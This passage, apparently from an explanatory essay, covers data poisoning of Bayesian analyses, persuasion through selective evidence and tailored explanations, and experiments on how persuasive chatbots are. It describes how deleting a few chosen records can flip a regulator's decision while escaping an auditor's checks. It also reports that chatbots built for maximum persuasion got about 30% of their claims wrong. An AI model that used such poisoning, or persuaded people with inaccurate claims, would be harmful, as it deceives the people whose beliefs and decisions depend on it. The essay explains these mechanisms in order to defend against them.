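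Simulations by Carreau and colleagues support this explanation. They generated 100 data points around a line with a slope of 0.3 and allowed the attacker ten changes. The attack had almost no effect when the points lay close to the line, but it cut the estimated slope to about 0.05 when they were widely scattered.

The altered microcredit result also looked more certain than the original, with a standard deviation of 3.22 instead of 6.02. An attacker can also make good evidence look inconclusive, which would suit a company that wants to delay regulation. In another simulation with 100 points, 25 changes doubled the standard deviation of the estimate.

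An attack can also change one conclusion without disturbing the rest of the analysis. In a set of 404 housing records, 30 changes reduced the estimated effect of the number of rooms on price from 3.2 to 0.8, but left that of a house's age almost unchanged. A reviewer who tested the data by checking whether it reproduced familiar findings about age would not have noticed the attack.

### Seven homes in Minnesota

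Most attackers care about what the victim does, so they don't need to control the victim's whole posterior. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) therefore considers attacks that target the decision directly. The attacker only needs to make their preferred action look better to the victim, on average, than each alternative.

Their example concerns radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. A regulator must decide whether to require protective work on a new house in Lake County, Minnesota, before anyone can measure the radon there. The work costs 2,000, and the regulator puts the health cost of doing nothing at 700 per unit of radon, capped at 50,000. Using a survey of 919 homes across the state's 85 counties, the regulator expects a health cost of 2,188 and so requires the work.

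A developer who wants to avoid the expense can delete homes from the survey, except in Lake County, where missing records would attract attention. Deleting seven homes in five other counties reduced the expected health cost to 1,976, which made doing nothing the regulator's best choice.

Deleting records from other counties can affect the result for Lake County because the regulator's model shares information between counties to make good use of sparse data. The model estimates each county's radon level partly from local measurements, and partly from the state-wide average and the relationship between radon and uranium in the soil. The researchers estimate that a lower predicted level for the county accounted for about 173 of the fall. Another 46 came from a smaller estimated variation between homes, which makes very high and very costly radon levels seem less likely. Two of the deleted homes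 had low readings, so an auditor who looked only for missing high readings would have overlooked them.

Naveiro and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and the loss the regulator assigns to each outcome. A public agency might publish most of this information. The attacker also has to get access to the records before the analysis, which may be harder.

An attacker doesn't always need to know the victim's prior. When Carreau and colleagues planned an attack on the housing data using the wrong prior, the attack still reduced the estimated effect of extra rooms from 3.21 to 0.57. A confident prior offered some protection. When the victim began almost sure that the effect was about 3, the estimate fell only to between 1.4 and 1.6. But such a prior would resist honest evidence of a small effect just as strongly.

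Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the original decision was close. The developer had to reduce the expected cost by 188, or about 9%. Six deletions brought it level with the 2,000 threshold, and the seventh reversed the decision. Each deletion reduced the expected cost by about 30 on average. At that rate, a county with an expected cost of 3,000 would have needed more than 30 deletions, and probably many more, since an attacker deletes the most effective records first. A few deletions may therefore be enough for someone who can choose among many decisions or who cares about a close one, but the result doesn't show that seven deletions can reverse any decision.

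### A prosecutor whose methods are public

Selecting evidence can change a target's conclusion even when the target knows how it was selected. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts anyone she considers at least 50% likely to be guilty, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

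With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a cruder test. Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and three in seven innocent defendants share its blood group. Out of 100 defendants, a blood-group test matches all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A match therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is enough for the judge to convict all 60 people who match. She does this even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to maximise convictions.

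The prosecutor can't go beyond 60%, because the judge's average posterior has to equal her prior. To see why, multiply each posterior by the probability of the result that produces it:

P(match) × P(guilty | match) + P(no match) × P(guilty | no match) = P(guilty and match) + P(guilty and no match) = P(guilty)

With the blood test, the judge's average posterior belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Any test that sometimes raises her belief must lower it at other times. She convicts only when her posterior is at least 50%, so convicting more than 60% of defendants would push the average above 30%. If she required 90% confidence, the prosecutor could get at most a third of them convicted.

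The prosecutor gains because unfavourable results don't hurt his case. When the blood doesn't match, the judge's belief in guilt drops from 30% to zero, but she would have acquitted at 30% anyway. If she were setting bail in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average bail would be the same whichever test he chose, so he would have no reason to prefer one. Like the radon attack, his strategy relies on a decision threshold.

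This kind of persuasion is common outside courtrooms. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that chooses which animal tests to run first. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that choose a coarse grading scale, so that employers learn less about students than the schools know.

It is debatable whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. The judge isn't deceived, since half of the people she convicts are guilty, exactly as she believes. But her verdicts are no more accurate than if she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence. She would be right in 70 cases out of 100 either way, but with the investigation she convicts 30 innocent people.

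### Why secret selection escapes the limit

The ceiling of 60% depends on the judge's knowledge of the investigation. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) writes that the theory concerns decision-makers who "understand how information is generated". Suppose instead that the judge believes the prosecutor tests each defendant once, when he secretly runs the test up to ten times. The test incriminates 80% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, and its errors are independent across runs. He shows her one incriminating result if he gets any, and one exonerating result if he doesn't.

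One incriminating result raises the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty from 30% to 63%, so she convicts. But an innocent defendant has an 89% chance of getting at least one incriminating result from ten tests, and a guilty defendant is almost certain to get one. The judge therefore convicts 92 defendants out of 100.

| Per 100 defendants | Perfect DNA test | Announced blood-group test | Ten secret tests |
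|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 30 | 60 | 92 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 62 |
| Judge's belief when she convicts | 100% | 50% | 63% |
| Share of those convicted who are guilty | 100% | 50% | 32% |
| Correct verdicts | 100 | 70 | 38 |

The judge's average belief is now about 59%, nearly twice her prior. She expects an incriminating result in 38% of cases and an exonerating one in the rest. At those frequencies her posteriors would average 30%, so the rule about averages still holds for the results she expects. The secret testing changes the frequencies without her knowledge. Unlike the blood test, which left her beliefs accurate, it leaves her 63% sure of guilt in cases where the true probability is 32%.

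A judge who heard hundreds of these cases might notice that incriminating results come up more than twice as often as they should, but a policymaker who reads a single microcredit trial has no such record to compare it with.

Once the judge knows about the testing, she can correct for it by asking how likely she was to see this report given how the prosecutor chooses what to show, not just how likely a single test is to incriminate. A guilty defendant is almost certain to produce at least one incriminating result, and an innocent one produces at least one 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.12 instead of 4, and the report raises her estimate of the probability of guilt only from 30% to 32%.

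Several institutions try to make selection public for this reason. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court case that requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence in the defendant's favour. They also note that major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Registration makes it harder to run ten trials and publish only one. Researchers can still choose a convenient design, but readers can see the choice and allow for it.

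An independent count is a simpler safeguard against deletion. If the radon surveyors had published the number of homes they visited, anyone could have noticed that the regulator's file held 912 records instead of 919. A count would not reveal whether someone had influenced which homes the surveyors visited.

### What silence reveals

Withholding evidence may not mislead a target who can tell that something is missing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them, and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. Suppose the product's quality is a grade from one to ten. A salesman whose product scores ten will reveal it. The buyer then knows that silence means nine or less, so a salesman with a nine does better by revealing it too. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until only a salesman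 with the worst product has nothing to gain by revealing its grade. The buyer can therefore assume the worst about anything withheld, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

A buyer should be equally suspicious of a vague claim. If the salesman says only that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer should conclude that the product barely meets it.

The argument fails when silence may have an innocent explanation. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, explains that the market can't read silence as the worst news if disclosure is costly or if a manager may have nothing to disclose. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the supplier for audited accounts and gets no reply. A solvent supplier would send its accounts if it had them, and an insolvent one would not. If 90% of solvent suppliers have audited accounts, silence is ten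 times as likely from an insolvent supplier, and the agent's estimate of the chance that this one is insolvent rises from 20% to 71%. If only half of them do, it rises to 33%. The agent therefore needs to know how often solvent suppliers have no audited accounts, and an insolvent supplier benefits when many solvent ones have none.

Even those with the best news sometimes withhold it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. A customer who assumed that undisclosed ratings were bad would have avoided some of the cleanest restaurants. Milgrom's model omits any reason a good restaurant might have to withhold its rating, such as a reputation that makes the rating unnecessary.

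Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of information. The salesman shows the k most favourable, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. Three excellent references are much stronger evidence from a supplier with three customers than from one with 300. The buyer needs to know N to make this adjustment, and Milgrom leaves open the case in which the salesman can hide how much information there is. Secret deletion is such a case. The regulator in Minnesota has no reason to draw any conclusion from the seven missing homes, because nothing indicates that they existed.

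### Checking for influential observations

An analyst who can't tell whether records are missing can still measure how much a conclusion depends on a few of the available records. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) provide a way to do this with little more computation than one additional analysis. They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results from prominent economics studies. This happened even where standard errors, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, were small, so a small standard error doesn't show that a result is safe from selection.

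*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to studies of gene activity. The analyst estimates how much the result would change if each observation were missing, ranks the observations by that influence, and adds up the largest influences until the total is enough to reverse the conclusion. The share of the data that must be dropped is the measure of robustness. The estimates are most accurate for small sets of observations. They become unreliable when reversing the conclusion would take a large share of the data, but the analyst then has less reason to worry.

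An attacker who recalculates each observation's influence as they delete data can change a conclusion with fewer deletions than this check predicts. Naveiro and colleagues note that ranking observations once by influence is essentially the simplest version of their own attack. They compared it with more elaborate versions on 152 soil samples from beside the river Meuse, where frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels. The estimated effect of flooding was 0.42, with a credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. An attack that kept recalculating influence needed 20 deletions to reduce the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. Ranking the samples once did not bring the estimate to zero even with 40 deletions.

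Deleting the 20 sites that appeared to support the link between flooding and zinc most strongly also worked poorly. The middle estimate was still 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero. Only eight of those sites were among the ones that the successful attack deleted. An analyst who tested the result this way would therefore have overestimated how much tampering it could survive.

The check can also use only the data the attacker left behind, so it can't identify a missing record, although it may show that the altered conclusion is fragile. In the microcredit case, the credible interval excluded zero by just 0.02, so removing one or two more businesses would probably have made it include zero again. But results can be equally fragile when nobody has tampered with the data, and surveys also lose records for ordinary reasons. Broderick and colleagues list people whom surveyors can't find,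 people who refuse to answer, and answers lost during processing. A fragile result is a reason to collect more data before acting, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

Removing duplicates is an even weaker defence. Carreau and colleagues point out that real data sets often contain genuine duplicates, which the analyst would lose, and that the attacker can switch to deleting data.

### Modelling the adversary

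A more direct defence is to include the possibility of selection in the likelihood. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the prosecutor tests each defendant once and reports the result honestly, and a 50% chance that he secretly runs up to ten tests and shows her an incriminating result if he gets one. An incriminating report then has a probability of 90% if the defendant is guilty and 55% if not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the report raises her belief that the defendant is guilty only from 30% to 41%, and she acquits.

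This protects innocent defendants from a dishonest prosecutor, but it also prevents an honest one from winning a conviction with a single sound test. The purchasing agent faced the same problem when it allowed for forged reports. An honest prosecutor can show the judge the laboratory's full log of tests, but an honest credit agency may have no similar remedy.

The judge doesn't have to be equally suspicious of everything the dishonest prosecutor says. He reports an exonerating result only when all ten tests exonerate the defendant, so she has no reason to discount such a report. It lowers her belief from 30% to about 9%, slightly further than a single honest test would. Knowing what a sender wants lets a reasoner discount only the evidence that serves that purpose. The regulator in Minnesota could likewise be more suspicious of data that favour developers, if developers are the only people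 with both a motive to tamper with the records and access to them. If campaigners for stricter rules could also delete homes from the records, the regulator would not know which way to adjust.

The calculation is much harder for a real data set. The judge had to consider two strategies, but the regulator would have to consider every set of homes the developer might have deleted, including their unknown radon levels. The regulator would also have to estimate how many homes the developer could risk deleting. Naveiro and colleagues report that existing Bayesian defences of this kind deal with attackers who disguise a new case at prediction time, but do not yet cover tampering with the data the model learns from. They suggest using attacks like their own to model the opponent.

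## Changing a conclusion by supplying an interpretation

A rival who can't remove any of the ten payment reports can still change what the purchasing agent takes them to show. The five late payments and five prompt ones left the agent 20% confident that the supplier was insolvent. Suppose the late payments are the most recent. The rival points this out and says that the supplier's business has obviously changed, so only the last five reports matter. An agent that accepts this stops counting the prompt payments. Each of the five late payments then doubles the odds of insolvency, raising them from 0.25 to 8, and the agent becomes 89% confident that the supplier is insolvent.

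The rival has changed the likelihoods in the agent's update rule without adding or hiding any evidence. The agent used to think an insolvent supplier was half as likely as a solvent one to make an early prompt payment, and now thinks both are equally likely to. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) develops a theory of this kind of persuasion. In one example, a presidential candidate does badly in Iowa and tells donors that only New Hampshire predicts the winner. The paper calls each interpretation a model, meaning a set of likelihoods, but "explanation" avoids confusion with language models.

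### How far an explanation can move a belief

In the theory, a listener starts with a prior, data that everyone can see, and a default explanation of the data. A persuader offers another explanation. The listener compares the two by their fit, which is how probable each makes the data, given her prior. If the persuader's explanation fits at least as well as her own, she adopts it and applies Bayes' rule with the new likelihoods. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people can judge explanations but need experts to supply them.

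Suppose the purchasing agent thinks a second supplier is 30% likely to be insolvent, and everyone knows that this supplier has just sold a warehouse. By default, the agent thinks any supplier had a 50% chance of selling one, solvent or not, so the sale doesn't affect its belief. A rival wants the agent to see the sale as a sign of distress. The fit of any explanation the rival offers is

fit = 0.3 × P(sale | insolvent) + 0.7 × P(sale | solvent)

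| Explanation of the sale | P(sale if insolvent) | P(sale if solvent) | Fit | Belief in insolvency if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: sales have nothing to do with solvency | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Only insolvent suppliers sell | 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Insolvent suppliers always sell, and two in seven solvent ones do | 100% | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| Every supplier is selling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

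The agent rejects the boldest explanation, that only insolvent suppliers sell warehouses, because it makes the sale less probable than the default explanation does. Only 30% of suppliers like this one are insolvent, so the chance of a sale would be at most 30%. The rival has to concede that some solvent suppliers sell too, which limits the agent's belief that this supplier is insolvent to 60%.

The general limit follows from Bayes' rule:

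new belief = P(data | claim, explanation) × prior / fit of the explanation

The first term can't exceed one, and the listener accepts only explanations that fit at least as well as her default. Therefore

new belief ≤ prior / fit of the default

Here that is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. An explanation that fits the data very well makes them unsurprising, so they give the listener little reason to change her mind.

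A person whose default interpretation fits the evidence poorly is easier to persuade, because the limit on what they can be led to believe rises as the fit falls. The rival could have made the agent certain of insolvency if the agent had thought a sale only 30% likely, but could have brought its belief in insolvency to at most 33% if it had thought a sale 90% likely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody can persuade a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw, since ordinary players make free throws all the time.

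The limit is also lopsided, because it is easier to make someone certain of what they already think likely. For example, the supplier could tell the agent that only a sound business can find a buyer for its warehouse. That explanation fits at 70%, which is better than the default, and it reduces the agent's belief in insolvency to zero.

Because the limit depends on the listener, a persuader does better by speaking to people privately. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants two investors to buy a fund that has had a good year, and each will buy if he is more than 50% confident that the fund is good. Pat starts at 20% and finds the good year fairly surprising, so the right explanation can raise his confidence to 57%. Oscar starts at 40% but thinks good years are common and show nothing about a fund's quality, so he rejects that explanation because it fits the good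 year too badly. The most favorable explanation that Oscar will accept raises Pat to just 38%, so the broker can sell to both only by giving them different explanations.

### Why an explanation fitted afterwards can beat the truth

People who know the true explanation can still be persuaded to adopt a false one that fits the evidence better. Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, the truth is that all five had the same chance of success. An investor who knows this, and who initially treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would estimate the sixth company's chance of success at 57%. A persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises her estimate to 80%. She adopts this false explanation because the actual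 record has a probability of 8.3% under it, compared with 1.7% under the true one.

The persuader has the advantage of seeing the record before choosing a break that fits it. An honest account of a random process has to spread its probability over all the records that could have occurred, so it never fits any one of them very well. If the investor were willing to consider any explanation, the persuader could raise her estimate to 99%.

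More data may not help the person being persuaded. A longer record gives the persuader more points at which to claim that something changed, and its exact sequence is even less probable under the true interpretation. Only data that can be interpreted in just one way limit what the persuader can claim. For example, if a candidate is 29, no interpretation of the polls can make them eligible to be president of the United States.

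Share prices are mostly noise, so they suit this kind of persuasion. In January 2019 one firm advised its clients to buy Amazon shares because the price was close to a floor the firm had drawn on a chart. Another analyst used the same prices to recommend betting on a fall. The firm drew its floor and a matching ceiling after seeing the prices, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the two lines make the price history four times as probable as random movement does.

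### Advisers, investors and a change of chief executive

People do respond to how well an explanation fits the data. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) showed pairs of participants ten years of a fictional company's results, each marked as a success or a failure. Both participants knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success might have changed then. One participant, the adviser, sent the other, the investor, a message giving the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. The investor then estimated the chance of success under the current chief executive and earned more for being accurate. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate. The investor didn't know which incentive the adviser had.

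Barron and Fries give an example of how an adviser might cheat. The chief executive actually changed after year 6, and the chance of success fell from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate says that the change came after year 3 and that the chance rose from 33% to 72%. The earlier date credits the new chief executive with more of the good years, and the lower chance before the change keeps the story consistent with the record. Advisers in the experiment generally adjusted their stories in this way.

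Investors with a self-interested adviser ended up further from the truth than those whose adviser gained from accuracy. This happened even when the adviser had seen only the public record and the investor knew it, so the advisers must have been changing how investors read the record. In another condition, investors saw the true process beside an adviser's story and had to pick the one closer to the truth. They picked the adviser's story 49% of the time, about what guessing would produce. But they weren't simply guessing, because they were less likely to believe a story when the researchers made its fit worse. The choice was hard partly because ten results don't distinguish very well between one date and another.

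Irrelevant facts can also change beliefs without any explanation. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, gave participants true details that had no bearing on which of two possibilities was correct. Bayes' rule requires no change in belief in this case, but participants often revised their beliefs as though the two possibilities were equally likely. They did so most often when the details appeared as clues in a story, and less often in an abstract version of the task with urns. Someone who wanted to weaken a well-founded belief might therefore only need to add irrelevant details to the evidence.

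### Several stories told in advance

A persuader who doesn't know what the data will be can prepare a story for each possibility. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) gives the example of a politician who wants a voter to consider him the rightful president whatever result the officials announce. Before the election, he tells her both that the voting system is fair and that his enemies may have rigged it.

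Suppose the voter thinks the candidate is 60% likely to be the real winner, and that a fair count names the right winner 95% of the time. If officials announce that he won, the fair-election story fits and her confidence rises to 97%. If they announce that he lost, that story would lower her confidence to 7%. But a defeat had only a 41% chance under the fair-election story and was certain under the rigged-election story, so she adopts the rigged-election story instead. A rigged count is no evidence about the real vote, so she stays at 60%. Her confidence can rise but not fall, which breaks the rule that limited the prosecutor, since the judge's posteriors had to average out to the judge's prior.

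Other pairs of stories can raise a belief whatever happens. Aina shows that when there are two possibilities and the listener starts at 50-50, a persuader with the right stories can produce any beliefs he likes. A listener who already holds a default explanation is harder to move. Aina finds suggestive evidence of the mechanism in the 2020 US presidential election. Before the vote, Donald Trump had alleged that postal ballots could be used to rig it.

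*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) tested whether people switch explanations like this. Participants saw a coloured ball and judged which of two bags, A or B, it came from. Two robots had each proposed a way of filling the bags, and each proposal was equally likely to be the real one. Participants were also shown the correct inference under each proposal, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each robot.

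In the researchers' illustration, one robot proposes that bag A holds one purple ball and bag B holds three, and the other proposes five in A and one in B. In both proposals, the rest of the six balls in each bag are orange. If the drawn ball is purple, the second proposal fits better and implies an 83% chance that it came from bag A. If the ball is orange, the first proposal fits better and implies a 63% chance. Anyone who follows the better-fitting proposal becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour is drawn. The correct probabilities for bag A are 60% after a purple ball and 43% after an orange one.

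A third of the participants' answers followed only the better-fitting proposal, and only 8% weighted the two proposals correctly. Another 18% weighted both equally, as if the colour of the ball revealed nothing about which proposal was real. In half of the pairs of answers that participants gave for the two colours, both answers had moved in the same direction. Nobody was trying to persuade the participants, and wishful thinking can't explain the result because they had no stake in either bag.

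Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, found people much harder to fool. Their participants chose between two advisers who disagreed about what caused what, for instance whether an investment affected the payoff directly or through something else. Participants could open any of 18 charts to check the advisers' claims. Three fifths found the relevant charts and consistently rejected explanations that the data contradicted. Another fifth caught only the simpler errors, and the rest did not use the data consistently. Tripling the stakes did not change these results.

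The two sets of results are compatible, since people seem to be good at rejecting an explanation that contradicts the facts but bad at distrusting one that fits them too neatly. A wrong explanation in Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment implied a correlation that was visibly absent. The advisers in Barron and Fries's experiment told stories that were consistent with the record, and only their closer fit to it distinguished them from the truth.

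### Discounting explanations that came afterwards

The investor can defend herself by allowing for the persuader's freedom to place the break after any of the entrepreneur's first four companies. The fit of "something changed" averages 3.8% over those four places. That is 2.3 times the fit of the honest explanation, compared with five times for the break the persuader chose. If she thought a change was 20% likely before seeing the record, she should now think it 36% likely. Weighting all the explanations accordingly gives the next company a 64% chance of success, compared with the persuader's 80%.

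That requires a list of everything the persuader might have said. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a cruder method, which is to require explanations from people with something to gain to fit the evidence better. If the purchasing agent accepted the rival's explanation of the warehouse sale only when it fitted 1.5 times as well as the default, the limit on the agent's belief would fall from 60% to 40%. An honest competitor with a correct explanation would have to meet the same standard.

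An agent can also check whether the explanation implies the right overall frequency of such news, as the listener does in *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023). An agent that knew half of all suppliers had sold a warehouse would reject the claim that every supplier was selling. It would still accept the explanation that moves its estimate to 60%, because that explanation implies exactly the right number of sales. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes a much stricter listener, who accepts that one thing causes another only if the data rule out every alternative. She would be very hard to mislead, but ordinary data seldom do so, and she would probably reject most true causal claims as well.

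None of this should depend only on when the explanation arrived. The politician told both of his stories before the vote, and Aina notes that a warning of fraud is more credible before a defeat than after one. The voter's best defence is to keep both stories in mind after the result. If she had thought the two equally likely at the start, an announced defeat would lower her confidence from 60% to 45%.

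### Hearing a rival persuader

Competition restrains persuaders. When Barron and Fries gave advisers a better-fitting story to compete against, the advisers made their own stories fit better and exaggerated less. But the theory predicts that competition returns the listener to her prior belief, which may not be what the evidence supports.

Suppose the supplier and its rival both offer the purchasing agent explanations of the warehouse sale. The supplier's claim that only sound businesses find buyers fits at 70%. To beat it, the rival needs an explanation that fits at least as well, and no such explanation can raise the agent's belief that the supplier is unsound above 43%. The supplier then needs a better-fitting explanation, and the two continue until one of them says that every supplier would have sold a warehouse. That explanation fits perfectly and leaves the agent's belief at 30%. In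 the entrepreneur's case, an optimist and a pessimist competing this way leave the investor's belief at 50%, although an honest reading of the record gives 57%.

Supplying an alternative interpretation suits anyone who wants the evidence to have no effect. Aina applies her theory to the "merchants of doubt" who offered alternative interpretations of research on smoking and the climate. A tobacco company that wants people to keep smoking needs only an explanation good enough to cancel the scientists' explanation, even if people aren't convinced that cigarettes are safe.

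An honest adviser is at a further disadvantage if she insists on explaining the data correctly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that she could do better with a false explanation that leads to the right conclusion. In the entrepreneur's case, one such explanation fits the data 29 times as well as the true one, and it lowers the highest estimate a persuader can achieve from 99% to 76%. But to protect the investor from a worse deception, the adviser would be deceiving him or her about the reasons for the conclusion, and she would lose her credibility if the investor found out.

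Supplying more facts isn't a reliable remedy either. Jain, an economist at HEC Paris, models a sender who provides data to a listener who also hears a biased narrator. In this model, more precise data inform the listener but also give the narrator more to misinterpret, and full disclosure can leave the listener worse off.

Barron and Fries tried three changes to their experiment that might have protected investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth. In 2025 they registered a follow-up, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, which includes a treatment where investors learn in every round what their adviser stands to gain.

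### Refusing to be argued with

The remaining defence is to ignore arguments one can't check. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" in a Slate Star Codex essay of the same name. When he was young, he found Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to those. He then read other cranks, whose theories were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in that field and decided to believe the professors.

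Alexander argues that this is correct Bayesian reasoning. If a false argument would have convinced him just as easily as a true one, then being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true (its likelihood ratio is one), and he should keep his prior. Keeping the prior is a stronger defence than discounting late explanations, because it works even against a persuader much cleverer than the listener. It would also stop a user from arguing a language model out of a correct answer.

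The reasoning holds only where the listener can't tell good arguments from bad at all. Suppose true arguments convince her 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. Ignoring one convincing argument makes little difference, since it would have raised a belief of 5% to only 7%. But if she ignores ten independent arguments that she found convincing, her belief stays at 5% when it should have risen to 75%.

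People who refuse to be persuaded also keep whatever they already believe, true or false. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He accepts that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He refuses to be persuaded only on subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and trusts his own judgement on the rest. For medicine, he favours institutions that review the studies and announce what to conclude, which protects people only as long as the institutions are sound.

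Alexander's experience with the cranks suggests a way to decide where refusal is justified. Someone testing a purchasing agent could give it sound and unsound arguments about suppliers' finances, engineering and legal disputes, and count how often each kind convinced it. The agent could then ignore arguments on the subjects where it told sound from unsound no better than chance, and keep learning about the others.

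An agent that can't judge an argument may still be wrong to do nothing. Suppose an engineer argues, in terms the agent can't follow, that a supplier's valves are going to fail. Replacing them would cost $50,000 and a failure would cost $1 million, so replacement is worthwhile if the engineer has more than about a 5% chance of being right. An agent that dismisses every such argument will eventually lose far more than it saves. But an attacker could exploit this reasoning by inventing a disaster in every message. The agent therefore needs a cheaper response than replacing the valves, such as paying to test one of them.

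## Chatbots that change people's minds

A conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot can shift a person's agreement with a policy, or belief in a conspiracy theory, by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. For political views, most of that change fades within months. A chatbot can select true evidence, invent false evidence and explain what it all means, and it can do this again for each objection. Nearly all the studies paid volunteers to discuss a topic the researchers chose. In a 2026 field trial where people used a chatbot for their own purposes, hidden persuasion barely changed their views.

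### Facts, training, size and personalisation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average persuasive conversation moved agreement by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the change.

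The researchers varied four things about the chatbots.

| Mechanism | What the researchers did | Added effect, in points | How it reaches the listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Told the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | More inputs |
| Training for persuasion | Used a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones | Inputs that exploit the existing update rule |
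| Model size | Compared models that took different amounts of computing to train | 1.6 for each tenfold increase | Better-made inputs |
| Personalisation | Gave the model the person's opinions and, in some versions, their background | 0.4 | Inputs fitted to the prior |

All four work through the inputs. Personalisation uses knowledge of a person's prior but doesn't change it beforehand, and a larger model makes the attacker more skilled without adding a new route of attack. Training for persuasion comes closest to an attack on the update rule. The second model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds, so it would favour whatever replies worked, including those that exploited any flaw in how people weigh arguments.

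This training also lowers the budget an attacker needs. It raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A rule that covered only the largest models would miss small models trained this way.

The experiment measured only how much models gained from knowing more about people in advance, since every model could already respond to what people wrote during the conversation. This may explain the weak result for personalisation, which is otherwise surprising because persuaders in theory gain by telling different people different stories.

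Facts were more persuasive than storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values or questions about their experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so this association is weaker evidence of causation than the comparisons in the table.

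When chatbots made more claims, those claims also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims passed a fact-check. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the instructions called for facts and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would shift people's views by 15.9 points and get 30% of its claims wrong.

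The false claims may be a by-product of asking the model for so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and this did not make it more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Champion debaters and a slower chatbot

Some comparisons between AI and human persuaders have been unequal. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots had an average effect of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a human advocate, but the human appeared in a video of a minute or less and couldn't respond to viewers.

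Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave humans a much better chance by recruiting 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, members of the public by 4.7 and the AI models by about 14. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

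Forty-three debaters then used a coaching tool for eight hours that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough that it could be due to chance.

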